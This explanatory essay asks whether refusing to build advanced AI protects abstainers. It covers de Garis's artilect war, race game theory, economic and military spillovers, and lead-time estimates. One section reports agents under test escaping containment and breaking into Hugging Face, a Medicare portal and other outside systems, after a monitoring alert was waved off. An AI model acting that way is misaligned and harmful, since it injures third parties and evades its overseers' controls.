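# Can Refusing to Build Advanced AI Stop Others from Imposing It?

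## The dilemma and the claims it rests on

Advanced artificial intelligence may affect even people who want nothing to do with it. Whether a person, a company or a country can escape its effects by declining to build it is a question of fact, strategy and ethics. The debate centres on superintelligence, an AI system that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all cognitive or economically relevant tasks. Supporters hope it would bring breakthroughs in science and medicine. Opponents fear loss of control, in which AI systems act outside effective human direction and nobody can regain control of them.

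In this debate, a builder is a firm or state that develops, or wants to develop, the most capable AI systems. An abstainer is a person, firm or state that could take part but declines, or that wants nobody to build advanced AI. An imposition is a serious effect, risk or restriction that falls on someone who has not agreed to it. This includes both dangers that builders create for other people and bans that other people force on builders.

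Both camps are now large. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks from technology, published a Statement on Superintelligence. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that this can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI research, signed. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that 64% of Americans in the institute's polling thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The institute is a party to the dispute, and two of the paper's authors are affiliated with it, but the paper reports that a Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborated the finding. On the other side, Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, announced a roadmap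 to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, cited his plan in arguing that a halt by the United States alone would benefit China.

### The argument

The dilemma has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Advanced AI, once someone builds it, affects people who refused it.
2. One party's refusal does not stop the others.
3. Stopping the others takes agreement or coercion.
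4. So either builders impose AI on abstainers, or abstainers impose restraint on builders.

Premise 1 is empirical. Whether it holds depends on what the systems do and how far their effects spread, so it can hold for some effects and not others. A school can keep chatbots out of its classrooms but has no way to stay out of a war that other people's AI helps to start. If loss of control ended in human extinction, abstainers would die too.

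Premises 2 and 3 are strategic because they concern how parties respond to one another. The claim that one refusal leaves the others building depends on replaceability, the degree to which others would do the same work if one builder stopped. Replaceability could be high for a programmer but low for one of only two states able to compete. The claim that only agreement or coercion stops a builder leaves out persuasion. A firm that becomes convinced its own project is too dangerous may drop it without a treaty or a threat.

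The conclusion is a moral claim because "impose" is a moral word. It covers both exposing people to a danger and forbidding people to pursue a project, and whether the two deserve equal weight depends on matters such as consent and compensation. The conclusion also does not strictly follow from the premises. Premise 3 allows for agreement, and if every party freely agrees to stop, nobody has imposed anything on anyone. The either/or conclusion depends on the unstated premise that some builders will never agree and will continue unless somebody forces them to stop.

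Three other possibilities would remove or weaken the dilemma. If engineers can contain AI's effects so that only people who want AI live with it, abstainers no longer have a complaint. If evidence persuades builders to stop, others are no longer imposing restraint on them. Finally, the October 2025 statement asks for a conditional prohibition, so building could resume once somebody met the condition. This would still delay builders and may still leave abstainers exposed later, so both impositions remain, but each is smaller than if the only options were building now and never building.

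### Persons, firms and states

Abstainers can be people, firms or states. A person abstains by turning down a job at an AI company, or merely by wanting nobody to build superintelligence. A firm abstains by staying away from the frontier, the highest level of AI capability any builder has reached at a given time. A state abstains by declining to fund or permit such work. Builders are firms and states, while individual engineers supply the labour and can withhold it.

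The levels complicate the argument because agreement at one level can be coercion at another, so whether anything has been imposed depends on whose consent counts. Suppose the governments of the United States and China signed a moratorium, an agreed or enforced halt to a defined kind of AI development. Both states would have consented, but their AI companies might not have, and a researcher in either country who wanted to continue would experience the treaty as a ban. Similarly, a government that chooses to race also commits the citizens who opposed racing.

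A single organization can also be both a builder and an abstainer. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, released a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed it, as Roussel and colleagues recount, and all three companies kept building. Signing the statement is well short of refusing to build, but someone who runs an AI company can fear where the field is heading and doubt that leaving it would help.

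States can be just as divided. In 2024 a US congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most intellectual work). In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) judged that this view had not yet significantly influenced American military and industrial policy, which mainly aimed for a general technological lead over China. They argue that a state can pursue such a lead without racing to superintelligence.

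### De Garis's Cosmists and Terrans

Hugo de Garis, an Australian researcher who spent the 1990s trying to build artificial brains, set out most of this dilemma long before any company could act on it. In *The 21st. Century Artilect* (1990), an essay written in May 1989, he predicted that within one or two generations engineers would be able to build machines more intelligent than people. He called such a machine an artilect, short for artificial intellect. He called people who favour letting artilects evolve freely Cosmists, and he called their opponents, who want humans to stay dominant on Earth, Terras and later Terrans. He returned to the subject in a book-length manuscript, *The Artilect War* (2001), and in a 2008 conference paper of the same title.

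Cosmists, as de Garis describes them, see the artilect as the next stage of evolution and would regard a permanent ban as a cosmic tragedy. Terrans reply that artilects might come to regard humans as pests. De Garis expected engineers to evolve these machines by trial and selection instead of designing them part by part, so nobody could predict how an advanced one would behave. In the later texts he added a third group, the Cyborgs, who want to become artilects by putting components into their own brains. He did not think they would defuse the conflict, because people would convert at different rates and Terrans would treat a converted human as an artilect in disguise.

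These texts contain all the premises of the dilemma. In the 2008 paper, Terrans object that Cosmists are gambling with Terran lives as well as their own. The same paper describes a rivalry between the defence ministries of China and the United States, in which neither can let the other get ahead in intelligent soldier robots. In 1989, de Garis doubted that a world state able to enforce a ban on building artilects would exist in time. The 2001 manuscript describes how a ban might be evaded. In its scenario, the United Nations responds to a serious accident by trying to cap machine intelligence at a level that is safe for humans. Japan, whose economy depends on robotics, sees that Korea or China might ignore the cap and take its markets, so it may refuse to comply. Committed Cosmists go underground or move to countries with lax policing, and democracies that want to catch people building artilects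 in their basements have to become more like police states.

De Garis expected war because the Terrans would face a deadline. Once advanced artilects existed, humans could no longer defeat them, so Terrans who meant to prevent extinction would have to attack the Cosmists before then, and they would accept killing a few million Cosmists to save billions of people. The Cosmists would anticipate this and arm themselves, and each side's preparations would confirm the other's fears. He concluded that a war fought with late 21st-century weapons would cause "gigadeath", the death of billions.

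That figure is the weakest part of the case. De Garis extrapolated it from the deaths in the Napoleonic Wars (1 million), the First World War (20 million) and the Second World War (50 to 100 million). Three data points are weak evidence of a trend, and even a well-supported trend would help estimate only how deadly such a war would be, not how likely it is.

His evidence that humanity will split into hostile camps is also slight. At the end of his lectures he asked audiences to vote yes or no on whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk of extermination, and the result usually fell between 60/40 and 40/60. People who attend a lecture on artilects don't represent humanity as a whole. He also noticed that most of the voters, like himself, were highly ambivalent. He took the even split as a sign of bitterness to come, but people who are torn seem readier to compromise than two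 camps of believers. The 64% of Americans in the later polling were answering a different question, which included an "until" condition that his ballot didn't offer.

De Garis leaves little room for compromise. He writes in the manuscript that the question of whether to build artilects has "a binary answer". He goes through eight scenarios in which humanity might avoid catastrophe and finds none likely enough to rely on. They include a quick Terran victory, the dying out of Cosmism, a world in which everybody becomes a cyborg, and several versions of a Cosmist escape into deep space. The list includes neither a negotiated limit nor a delay, although the United Nations cap in his own story is a negotiated limit. He rules out bargaining by giving each side an absolute value. His Terrans accept no risk, and his most fanatical Cosmists count one artilect as worth a trillion trillion human beings.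 Such people may exist, but he does not show that they would control governments.

His own position was less stark than his theory and fell between the two camps. "Publicly I'm Terran", he wrote, and "Privately I'm Cosmist". He went on building artificial brains while warning the public about them. He thought it premature to stop the research in 2001, but wanted humanity to be ready to decide once machines threatened to overtake people.

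He also considered containment, which would defeat the first premise. In the 1989 essay, he suggested that spacecraft might carry the Cosmists to a distant planet, where they could build their artilects and live with the consequences. But he recognized that the artilects might come back.

De Garis's fear of hidden workshops depends on artilects being cheap to make. Katzke and Futerman, like Roussel and colleagues, assume nearly the opposite, that superintelligence would take so much computing infrastructure that only a very few rich states could compete to build it. If they are right, a ban would be easier to police than de Garis supposed, but the rivalry between those states would remain.

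### Two games

De Garis assumed that rival defence ministries could not risk stopping. Whether that is true depends on what each side wants most, which game theory, the mathematical study of strategic decisions, can express compactly. Its central idea is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no party can gain by changing only its own choice. Roussel and colleagues illustrate it with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but care more about being together. Going together to either shop is an equilibrium, even though one friend would prefer the other shop. The theory identifies both outcomes as stable but does not predict which one the friends will reach.

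In the tables below, two states each choose between holding back and racing to superintelligence. State A's result comes first in each cell, and the numbers are ranks, from 4 for the outcome a state likes best down to 1 for the worst. The prisoner's dilemma looks like this:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A does better by racing (4 against 3). If B races, A still does better by racing (2 against 1). The same is true for B, so both race and end up with 2, although each would prefer the 3 from mutual restraint. Mutual racing is the only Nash equilibrium. A promise to hold back is worth little here, because each state gains by breaking it even if it is certain the other will keep its word.

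In a trust dilemma, which game theorists also call an assurance game or stag hunt, the ranks 3 and 4 change places:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each state now likes mutual restraint best. If B holds back, A wants to hold back too (a payoff of 4 against 3), and A races only if it expects B to race (2 against 1). There are two equilibria, one in which both hold back and one in which both race. A state that races out of fear in this game is building AI even though it would prefer that both states hold back.

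Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, the payoffs are 2 and 0, and the racer must get the 2 for the game to be a trust dilemma. Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so holding back is better whenever *p* is greater than 1/9. These payoffs are invented, and less extreme ones would require more trust. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing would be better whatever the value of *p*.

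Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a state that cares above all about its survival still builds superintelligence. The United States believes there is a 10% chance that it would lose control of a superintelligence it built. It also believes that if it abstains, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, resulting in either loss of control or Chinese military dominance, which the United States considers equally bad. It therefore builds, because that carries the lower risk. But the 20% estimate depends on China's conduct, which can change. An agreement that brought the figure below 10% would reverse the decision.

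Which payoff table applies therefore matters a good deal for the claim that stopping others takes agreement or coercion. In a prisoner's dilemma, neither state has reason to keep an agreement unless penalties or something else changes what each side stands to gain. In a trust dilemma, good evidence that one side is holding back gives the other enough reason to do the same, without coercion.

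## How building reaches people who abstain

Most people and most countries will never be able to build superintelligence. The race matters to them only if AI affects people who refused it, which is the first premise of the dilemma. It could reach them through their own use of AI, through economic competition, through the military and intelligence advantage it gives others, and through accidents. Abstainers can usually block personal use, and they can reduce economic and military pressure with some sacrifice, but they have almost no way to block accidents.

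Declining to build AI is also different from declining to use it. A country with no frontier AI company can still buy AI services from abroad, which helps it keep up economically but makes it dependent on the seller.

### Personal use

A person can refuse to open a chatbot, but refusing does less when someone else chooses the software. A job applicant rarely decides whether an employer sorts applications with AI, and may never find out. Governments can require employers to disclose the practice or offer a human alternative, so ordinary law can address much of this problem.

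Other people's use of AI can still have side effects. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, drew attention to an ABC News report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user outside the period the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the change. The harm was trivial, but the other customer had no say in it.

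### Economic competition

A worker who will not use AI can still lose a job to someone who does, or work in an occupation where employers are hiring fewer people. So far there is evidence of pressure on some workers but not of a general collapse. In a paper whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. This gap does not by itself prove that AI was the cause, but if it was, refusing to use AI would have been little protection, because employers decide how many junior staff to hire.

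Firms seem freer to refuse AI, at least for now. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) that 22% of US firms used AI, up from 18% eight months earlier. Large companies are adopting it faster. The consultancy McKinsey found in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision), up from 27% a year before. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. If most adopters see no effect on profit, firms that refuse AI have probably not lost much yet.

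The gap between countries could grow much larger, because differences in growth compound. If a builder economy and an abstaining economy start at the same size, and the builder economy grows 10% a year while the abstaining one grows 2%, the builder economy will be (1.10/1.02)^*t* times as large after *t* years.

| Years | Builder economy | Abstaining economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 1.0 |
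| 5 | 161 | 110 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 259 | 122 | 2.1 |
| 20 | 673 | 149 | 4.5 |

Both rates are illustrative, and the result is sensitive to them. If AI raised the builder's growth only to 3%, its economy would be about 10% larger than the abstaining country's after ten years, instead of more than twice as large. The example also assumes that the abstaining country gains nothing from AI made elsewhere. If it bought AI services, its growth would probably rise, although some of the extra income would go to the builder.

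The abstaining economy in the table is 22% larger after ten years than when it started, and people who care only about their own standard of living may be content with that. But it loses relative position, which matters when countries bid against each other for energy, computer chips or skilled workers. The abstaining government can put tariffs on goods made cheaply with AI, but then its citizens pay more for them. Keeping its engineers from moving abroad would be harder, and few democracies would try.

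### Military and intelligence advantage

Relative economic size also matters for defence. If both countries in the example spent 2% of national income on their armed forces, the builder's military budget would be 2.1 times the abstainer's after ten years. Advanced AI might add to that lead by helping the builder read other states' communications, find weaknesses in their networks or design better weapons. The builder could benefit without attacking anyone, since a government that expects to lose a conflict may give way.

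A state that abstains from building advanced AI can still face rivals made stronger by it. It can respond by improving its defences, relying on the weapons it already has or allying itself with a builder. Improving defences may work well against present threats to computer networks. In a 2026 advisory, Australia's Department of Home Affairs warned government bodies that frontier AI increases the risk from known vulnerabilities and old systems. An agency faces that risk whether or not it uses AI. But the department also told agencies that they "do not need access to the most advanced frontier AI models" to protect themselves and could rely on established security measures instead, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*.

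The cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, gave similar advice. They urged organisations to install security updates faster because AI was helping attackers exploit newly disclosed flaws more quickly, according to Defence Connect's *AI is ‘rapidly transforming’ cyber security risk, Five Eyes agencies warn*. This advice is sound for current hackers and models, but it does not guarantee protection against a rival with superintelligence, and it does nothing about better weapons.

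An alliance can give broader protection, but it can also leave a country dependent on its allies. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, points out that access to advanced chips and models may come to depend on geopolitical alliances. Countries other than the United States and China could then have to work within systems shaped by decisions they did not make. Some opponents of an AI race also expect the first state that controls a superintelligence to stop everyone else from building one. An abstainer might not mind that ban, but it would have to live under a state powerful enough to enforce it.

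### Accidents and loss of control

An alliance with a builder does not protect a country from the builder's accidents. In 2026, AI agents that companies were still developing or testing broke into the systems of outside organisations, though nobody at the companies had told them to.

The best documented case involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its models, running as agents, in an environment that it meant to keep off the internet. The agents got out, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), they downloaded four private code repositories, reached limited internal data, and used Hugging Face users' login credentials that were already exposed online. OpenAI's *The Hugging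 Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that an agent had broken into an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud platform.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, informed Hugging Face the next day and told the public on 21 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered its part in the attack when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

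OpenAI also had earlier chances to intervene. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop. Hugging Face, which had no part in that decision, bore the consequences.

Afterwards OpenAI isolated the model mainly responsible, delayed some training and tightened its security. Its plan of action covers security and containment, monitoring, alignment (getting AI systems to act as their developers intend) and incident response, but has no section on compensating outsiders. OpenAI also invited METR and Redwood Research, two independent AI safety organisations, to examine the incident. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, so their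 review excludes the warnings in May and June.

Services Australia, the government agency that runs the public health insurance programme Medicare, is a better example of an abstainer than Hugging Face, which is itself an AI company. In June an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine hacked into the agency's Medicare statistics portal. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) that the agent had accessed "both public and non-public files", though investigators did not believe at that stage that it had reached personal information. OpenAI likewise said its review had found no evidence of access to patient records.

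The delay was much longer than in the Hugging Face case. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), drawing on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, dates the breach to 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, the company emailed Services Australia's mailbox for security tips from the public. The agency noticed the email the next day. Albanese's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email, and he told the public on 24 September.

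Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that the company should have informed those affected much sooner. He agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By then OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, and it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. A model from Anthropic, a rival developer, also entered the systems of three outside organisations after Anthropic mistakenly gave it internet access, as Braddish describes in *Anthropic’s Claude AI model hacked three companies during safety testing*.

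Australia got an apology, an offer of technical briefings and Kwon's testimony. Federal police told the inquiry they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a republished news story. Kwon suggested that Australian organisations invest more in protecting their websites. They may well need to, since hackers could use similar agents deliberately, but organisations that had not built the agents would bear the cost.

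The government's main response concerns future incidents. In November it accepted a review's recommendations, including a duty on AI companies to report such breaches. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that the government also plans an AI safety regulator that can impose significant penalties, and that legislation is due in 2027.

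These incidents show that AI under development can harm outsiders without anyone intending it, and that the outsiders may depend on the builder to tell them about it. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact of the Australian incident "relatively minor" in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, and said the Medicare system itself had not been compromised.

The incidents do not establish that AI could cause human extinction. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign policy institute, writes that OpenAI "effectively lost control of its technology" in the Hugging Face case. That was a fair description for several days, until OpenAI regained control by stopping the test runs and isolating the model. The agents were looking for answers to test questions, and OpenAI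 had deliberately switched off some safeguards to measure what they could do. Neither case is evidence of a system that could kill everyone, which would need to withstand attempts to shut it down, have the means to kill on an enormous scale, and have some goal that led it to do so.

Agents seeking only test answers got past OpenAI's controls, and an outside company was the first to detect the break-in. This weakens one reason for confidence, the expectation that builders will notice a misbehaving system in time. OpenAI itself calls the incident a "warning shot".

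### Benefits to abstainers

Abstainers can also gain from work they wanted no part in. If AI helps a company discover a medicine, patients can take it whatever they think of AI, and other manufacturers can copy it once the patent expires. A country can use capable models without building frontier ones. Kumari cites figures from Larridin, a platform that measures AI use, showing that some Chinese models could handle about 75% of engineering tasks at around one-fifth of the cost of American models. The Chinese company DeepSeek lets anyone download its R1 model, so an organisation can run and adapt it without depending on a closed service.

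These benefits weaken abstainers' complaint. Someone who faces a small risk from AI but recovers from a serious illness because of it may be better off overall. A builder could fairly object to a critic who counted harms such as break-ins but ignored benefits such as medicines.

The benefits are easier to refuse than the harms, though. A patient can turn down a drug, but Services Australia had no chance to refuse the agent that entered its portal. Builders can also set prices and limit access, so the people who bear a risk may not benefit. Free models bring some benefits and some risks, because hackers can download them too. OpenAI expects that other developers' models, including open-source ones, will soon match the capabilities of the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

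### The Old Order Amish

The Old Order Amish are probably the best-known example of people living apart from much modern technology. They are a group of Christian communities with roughly 400,000 members, mostly in the United States. Each local church district decides what its members may own and use. Many districts allow members to ride in a hired car but not to own one, or to keep a telephone in a shed but not in the house. The Amish trade with outsiders and go to modern hospitals. Most of their children join the church as adults, and their population roughly doubles every twenty years, so the arrangement works by their own standards.

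Economic competition still affects people who abstain from a technology. When American dairies began to require refrigerated milk tanks, many Amish farmers who did not use grid electricity installed tanks cooled by diesel engines. This let them keep selling milk without breaking their rule, but the buyers had chosen the new standard. Rising land prices have also pushed many Amish families out of farming and into carpentry and other small businesses.

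Their way of life also depends on legal exemptions. In 1961 federal tax officials seized three horses from Valentine Byler, an Amish farmer in Pennsylvania who refused to pay Social Security tax because his community looked after its own elderly. In 1965 Congress exempted self-employed members of such religious groups from the tax. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the Supreme Court ruled that Wisconsin could not force Amish parents to send their children to school beyond the eighth grade.

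The Court was less accommodating in *United States v. Lee* (1982). It ruled against an Amish employer who had refused to pay Social Security tax for his Amish workers, partly on the grounds that an exemption would impose the employer's faith on his employees. Congress later granted an exemption where both employer and employee belong to a religious group like the Amish. Because that exemption is statutory, a later Congress could repeal it.

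The Amish are pacifists, so other people have to defend the country they live in. American law has let conscientious objectors do civilian work instead of fighting, but during the First World War, the US Army imprisoned several Hutterites, members of a related pacifist group, for refusing military service. Two of them died. Most Hutterite colonies in the United States were then able to move to Canada because it was willing to take them.

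A country that abstains from AI is in some ways in a weaker position than the Amish. No government above it can grant it exemptions, and it has to find an ally if it wants others to defend it. The Amish also refuse technologies that do not usually destroy their communities when neighbours ordinarily use them. A tractor on the next farm may put an Amish farmer under pressure, but he can keep ploughing with horses. His way of life would not protect him from nuclear fallout or from a superintelligence that had escaped control.

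### Countries without frontier developers

Australia has no frontier AI company, but it can still refuse some of what AI builders want. The government ruled out a copyright exception for text and data mining, the automated copying and analysis of large collections of works, in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*. It also refused OpenAI and Anthropic copyright exemptions for training models and told them to negotiate licences with Australian rights holders. Its ban on social media for children under 16 shows that it can restrict foreign technology products within its borders, and it could place similar limits on chatbots. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026) reports that new laws may also bring stricter oversight of data centres.

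Such refusals apply mainly to what companies do in Australia. A developer that dislikes Australian copyright law can train its model in a country with looser rules. Fines are most effective against companies that sell to Australians or own assets there, and strict rules may lead a company to withdraw its products. Other governments may also object, and Washington had already criticised the social media ban, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic said they would welcome a law requiring them to report breaches, but that would be a much lighter burden than an order to stop building.

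Even a complete ban on AI products in Australia would not have prevented the Medicare breach, because the agent was an internal OpenAI system that reached the portal over the internet. Services Australia could have secured the portal better, or taken it offline and left researchers without the statistics, but it could not have vetoed OpenAI's test. In September 2026, Australia and 21 other countries signed a joint statement calling for global oversight of AI development, according to Republic World's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Into Australia's Medicare Statistics Portal, Says Australian PM Albanese*. The statement cannot compel the governments that host the builders to act, and Australia would need other countries to join it in putting real pressure on them.

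## What changes when one builder stops

OpenAI could have stopped its own tests, although Australia had no way to. Builders often reply that such restraint is pointless because someone else will build advanced AI if they don't. This can mean that stopping changes nothing, that it delays progress at the frontier only a little, or that it hands the lead to someone worse. People tend to shift between these claims, but they don't fit together well, since a firm whose exit changed nothing could not make the world more dangerous by leaving.

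Which claim is closest to the truth depends on how easily the builder can be replaced. When one engineer turns down a job at a large AI company, the company loses some time and the difference in skill between that engineer and the next candidate. If hundreds of engineers refuse, the company has to go further down its list, and the difference grows. A whole company is harder to replace, because a rival would need its chips and staff as well as its ideas.

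### The lead-time calculation

Suppose the leading builder stops for good and its rivals continue at the same speed. If the next builder is *L* months behind, the frontier stands still for *L* months while that builder catches up, and then advances at the old pace. Everything the leader would have built arrives *L* months late. If the leader was four months ahead and would have built a dangerous system in 24 months, a rival builds it in 28.

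Under these assumptions, the delay is never longer than the lead, no matter how long the leader stops building. If the leader pauses for less time than its lead and then resumes, the delay equals the length of the pause.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines models' scores on many tests into one number, gives a rough measure of these leads. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (2026), Edwards and Emberson of the research organisation Epoch AI compared closed models with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They found that since January 2026 the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index.

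If every closed developer stopped and the open ones carried on unaffected, we should therefore expect a delay of four months. When only one firm stops, the next builder is usually another closed developer close behind it. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, but Epoch AI found that no later model had led for much more than three months. The lead has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median model led for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. If every American developer stopped, Chinese firms would probably take the lead. Epoch AI found that their models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023.

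| Who stops | Who then leads | Rough delay |
|---|---|---|
| One leading firm | Another closed developer | 7 weeks (median time a model has led) |
| Every closed developer | Open-weight developers | 4 months (average since January 2026) |
| Every American developer | Chinese developers | 7 months (average since 2023, range 4 to 14) |

The averages cover different periods, so the table does not show that open developers are ahead of Chinese ones. Many companies are in both groups.

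All these figures are based on released models. Seven weeks is only a rough guide to one firm's lead over another, because a company may be testing a much better model that it has not released, and a model can lose the top place to its own developer's next release. Standard tests may also make followers look closer than they are. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public and private tests and concludes that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. If so, the delay in the second row would be nearer eight months.

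These lags measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. The pseudonymous writer scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes this from the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. In April 2026, for example, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, an open model that scored 151.6 on the index. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scored 153.5, so on Epoch AI's figures Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind. How long Moonshot would need to match the best closed models of April 2026 depends on its chips, its staff and how much it can learn from other companies' models, and a leader's exit could change all of these.

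### When rivals change speed

Let *s* be the rivals' speed after the leader stops, as a multiple of their speed before. A system that the leader would have built after *T* months now arrives after (*L* + *T*)/*s* months. With a lead of four months and a system due in 24 months, the results are:

| Rivals' speed | Months to reach the leader's last level | Months until the system arrives | Delay in months |
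|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5.0 | 35.0 | 11.0 |
| 0.9 | 4.4 | 31.1 | 7.1 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 28.0 | 4.0 |
| 1.25 | 3.2 | 22.4 | −1.6 |

Over two years, a modest change in the rivals' speed matters more than the original lead. The delay nearly triples if they slow by a fifth and disappears if they speed up by about 17%. If they speed up by more than that, the dangerous system arrives earlier than if the leader had kept building.

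If a leading developer stops, its rivals may slow down too, mainly because they would have less to copy. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how companies with less computing power can reconstruct a leader's methods from public information, gossip and new recruits. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several other developers produced similar models within months. Followers can also train on a leading model's answers, which people in the industry loosely call distillation. Epoch AI guesses that this makes a tenfold gap in computing power several times smaller but does not close it.

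Both methods work better for catching up with a leader than for overtaking it. If the leader stopped, its followers could go on copying until they reached its last level, but would then have to find the next advance themselves. This would lengthen the delay considerably if the leader were far ahead of everyone. If several firms were near the frontier, followers would copy another one.

There are also reasons to expect rivals to speed up. Epoch AI argues that computing power is the biggest factor in determining which companies can compete at the frontier. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on it as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. If a company of that size closed, rivals could rent its data centres, hire its researchers and sign up its customers. A firm that wanted its exit to make a difference would have to keep its chips away from other builders, perhaps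 by using them for safety research.

Some investors might take a leading company's exit as a warning about the whole industry, while others might see a gap in the market. No leading AI company has permanently stopped, so any value of *s* is a guess. The claim that stopping changes nothing is still hard to defend, because it would require the company to have no lead or its rivals to speed up by exactly enough to offset its exit.

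### Leaving the lead to someone worse

Anthropic's core safety pledge, as described in Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*, was to stop training new models unless it could guarantee specific safety measures in advance. It dropped the pledge in February 2026. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

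According to Anthropic's new policy, if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the result could be "a world that is less safe" (quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Anthropic still requires a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, but CBC News' *Anthropic, the AI company with a safety-first reputation* reports that it will hold back development only while it believes it has a "significant lead".

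This argument works only if the next builder would be less careful and a careful builder can use its lead to reduce the danger. The second condition is plausible, since a leader can study the most capable models before anyone else has them and can show competitors and governments that a safety measure is affordable. The first is harder to judge. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, so if Anthropic had stopped alone, another American company would probably have led. The relevant comparison is therefore mostly with the precautions at OpenAI or Google, rather than with those of a reckless foreign government. Every company also has a motive to see itself as the most careful, which cannot be true of them all.

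The condition about a significant lead uses the same logic as the lead-time calculation. A company that is six months ahead can pause for three and still be in front. But if leads usually last about seven weeks, the condition permits only short pauses. If every developer adopted the same rule, a clear leader might pause, but nobody would when several firms were level, which is also when each is most tempted to cut corners.

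### Grace's case for slowing down

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that people who feared advanced AI had given up on restraint too easily. She said they were ready to try building a superhumanly good machine to save the world, but considered it hopelessly ambitious to persuade people not to build a dangerous one. She was unsure whether any particular attempt to slow AI was wise, but tentatively guessed yes. She mainly wanted people to put as much effort into the idea as they put into technical safety.

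Much of what Grace proposed needs no worldwide treaty. People can decline to advance the technology, persuade funders and chip makers to do the same, move money to safer research, or help companies agree in advance on when they would pause. People can also behave alike without any agreement. Grace's example is that hardly anyone eats sand, because hardly anyone wants to. If advanced AI is bad for whoever builds it, good information might be enough to stop many builders. But builders would have to believe it, and in 2022 the researchers she cited were far from certain, with the median survey respondent putting the chance of AI causing human extinction at 5 to 10%.

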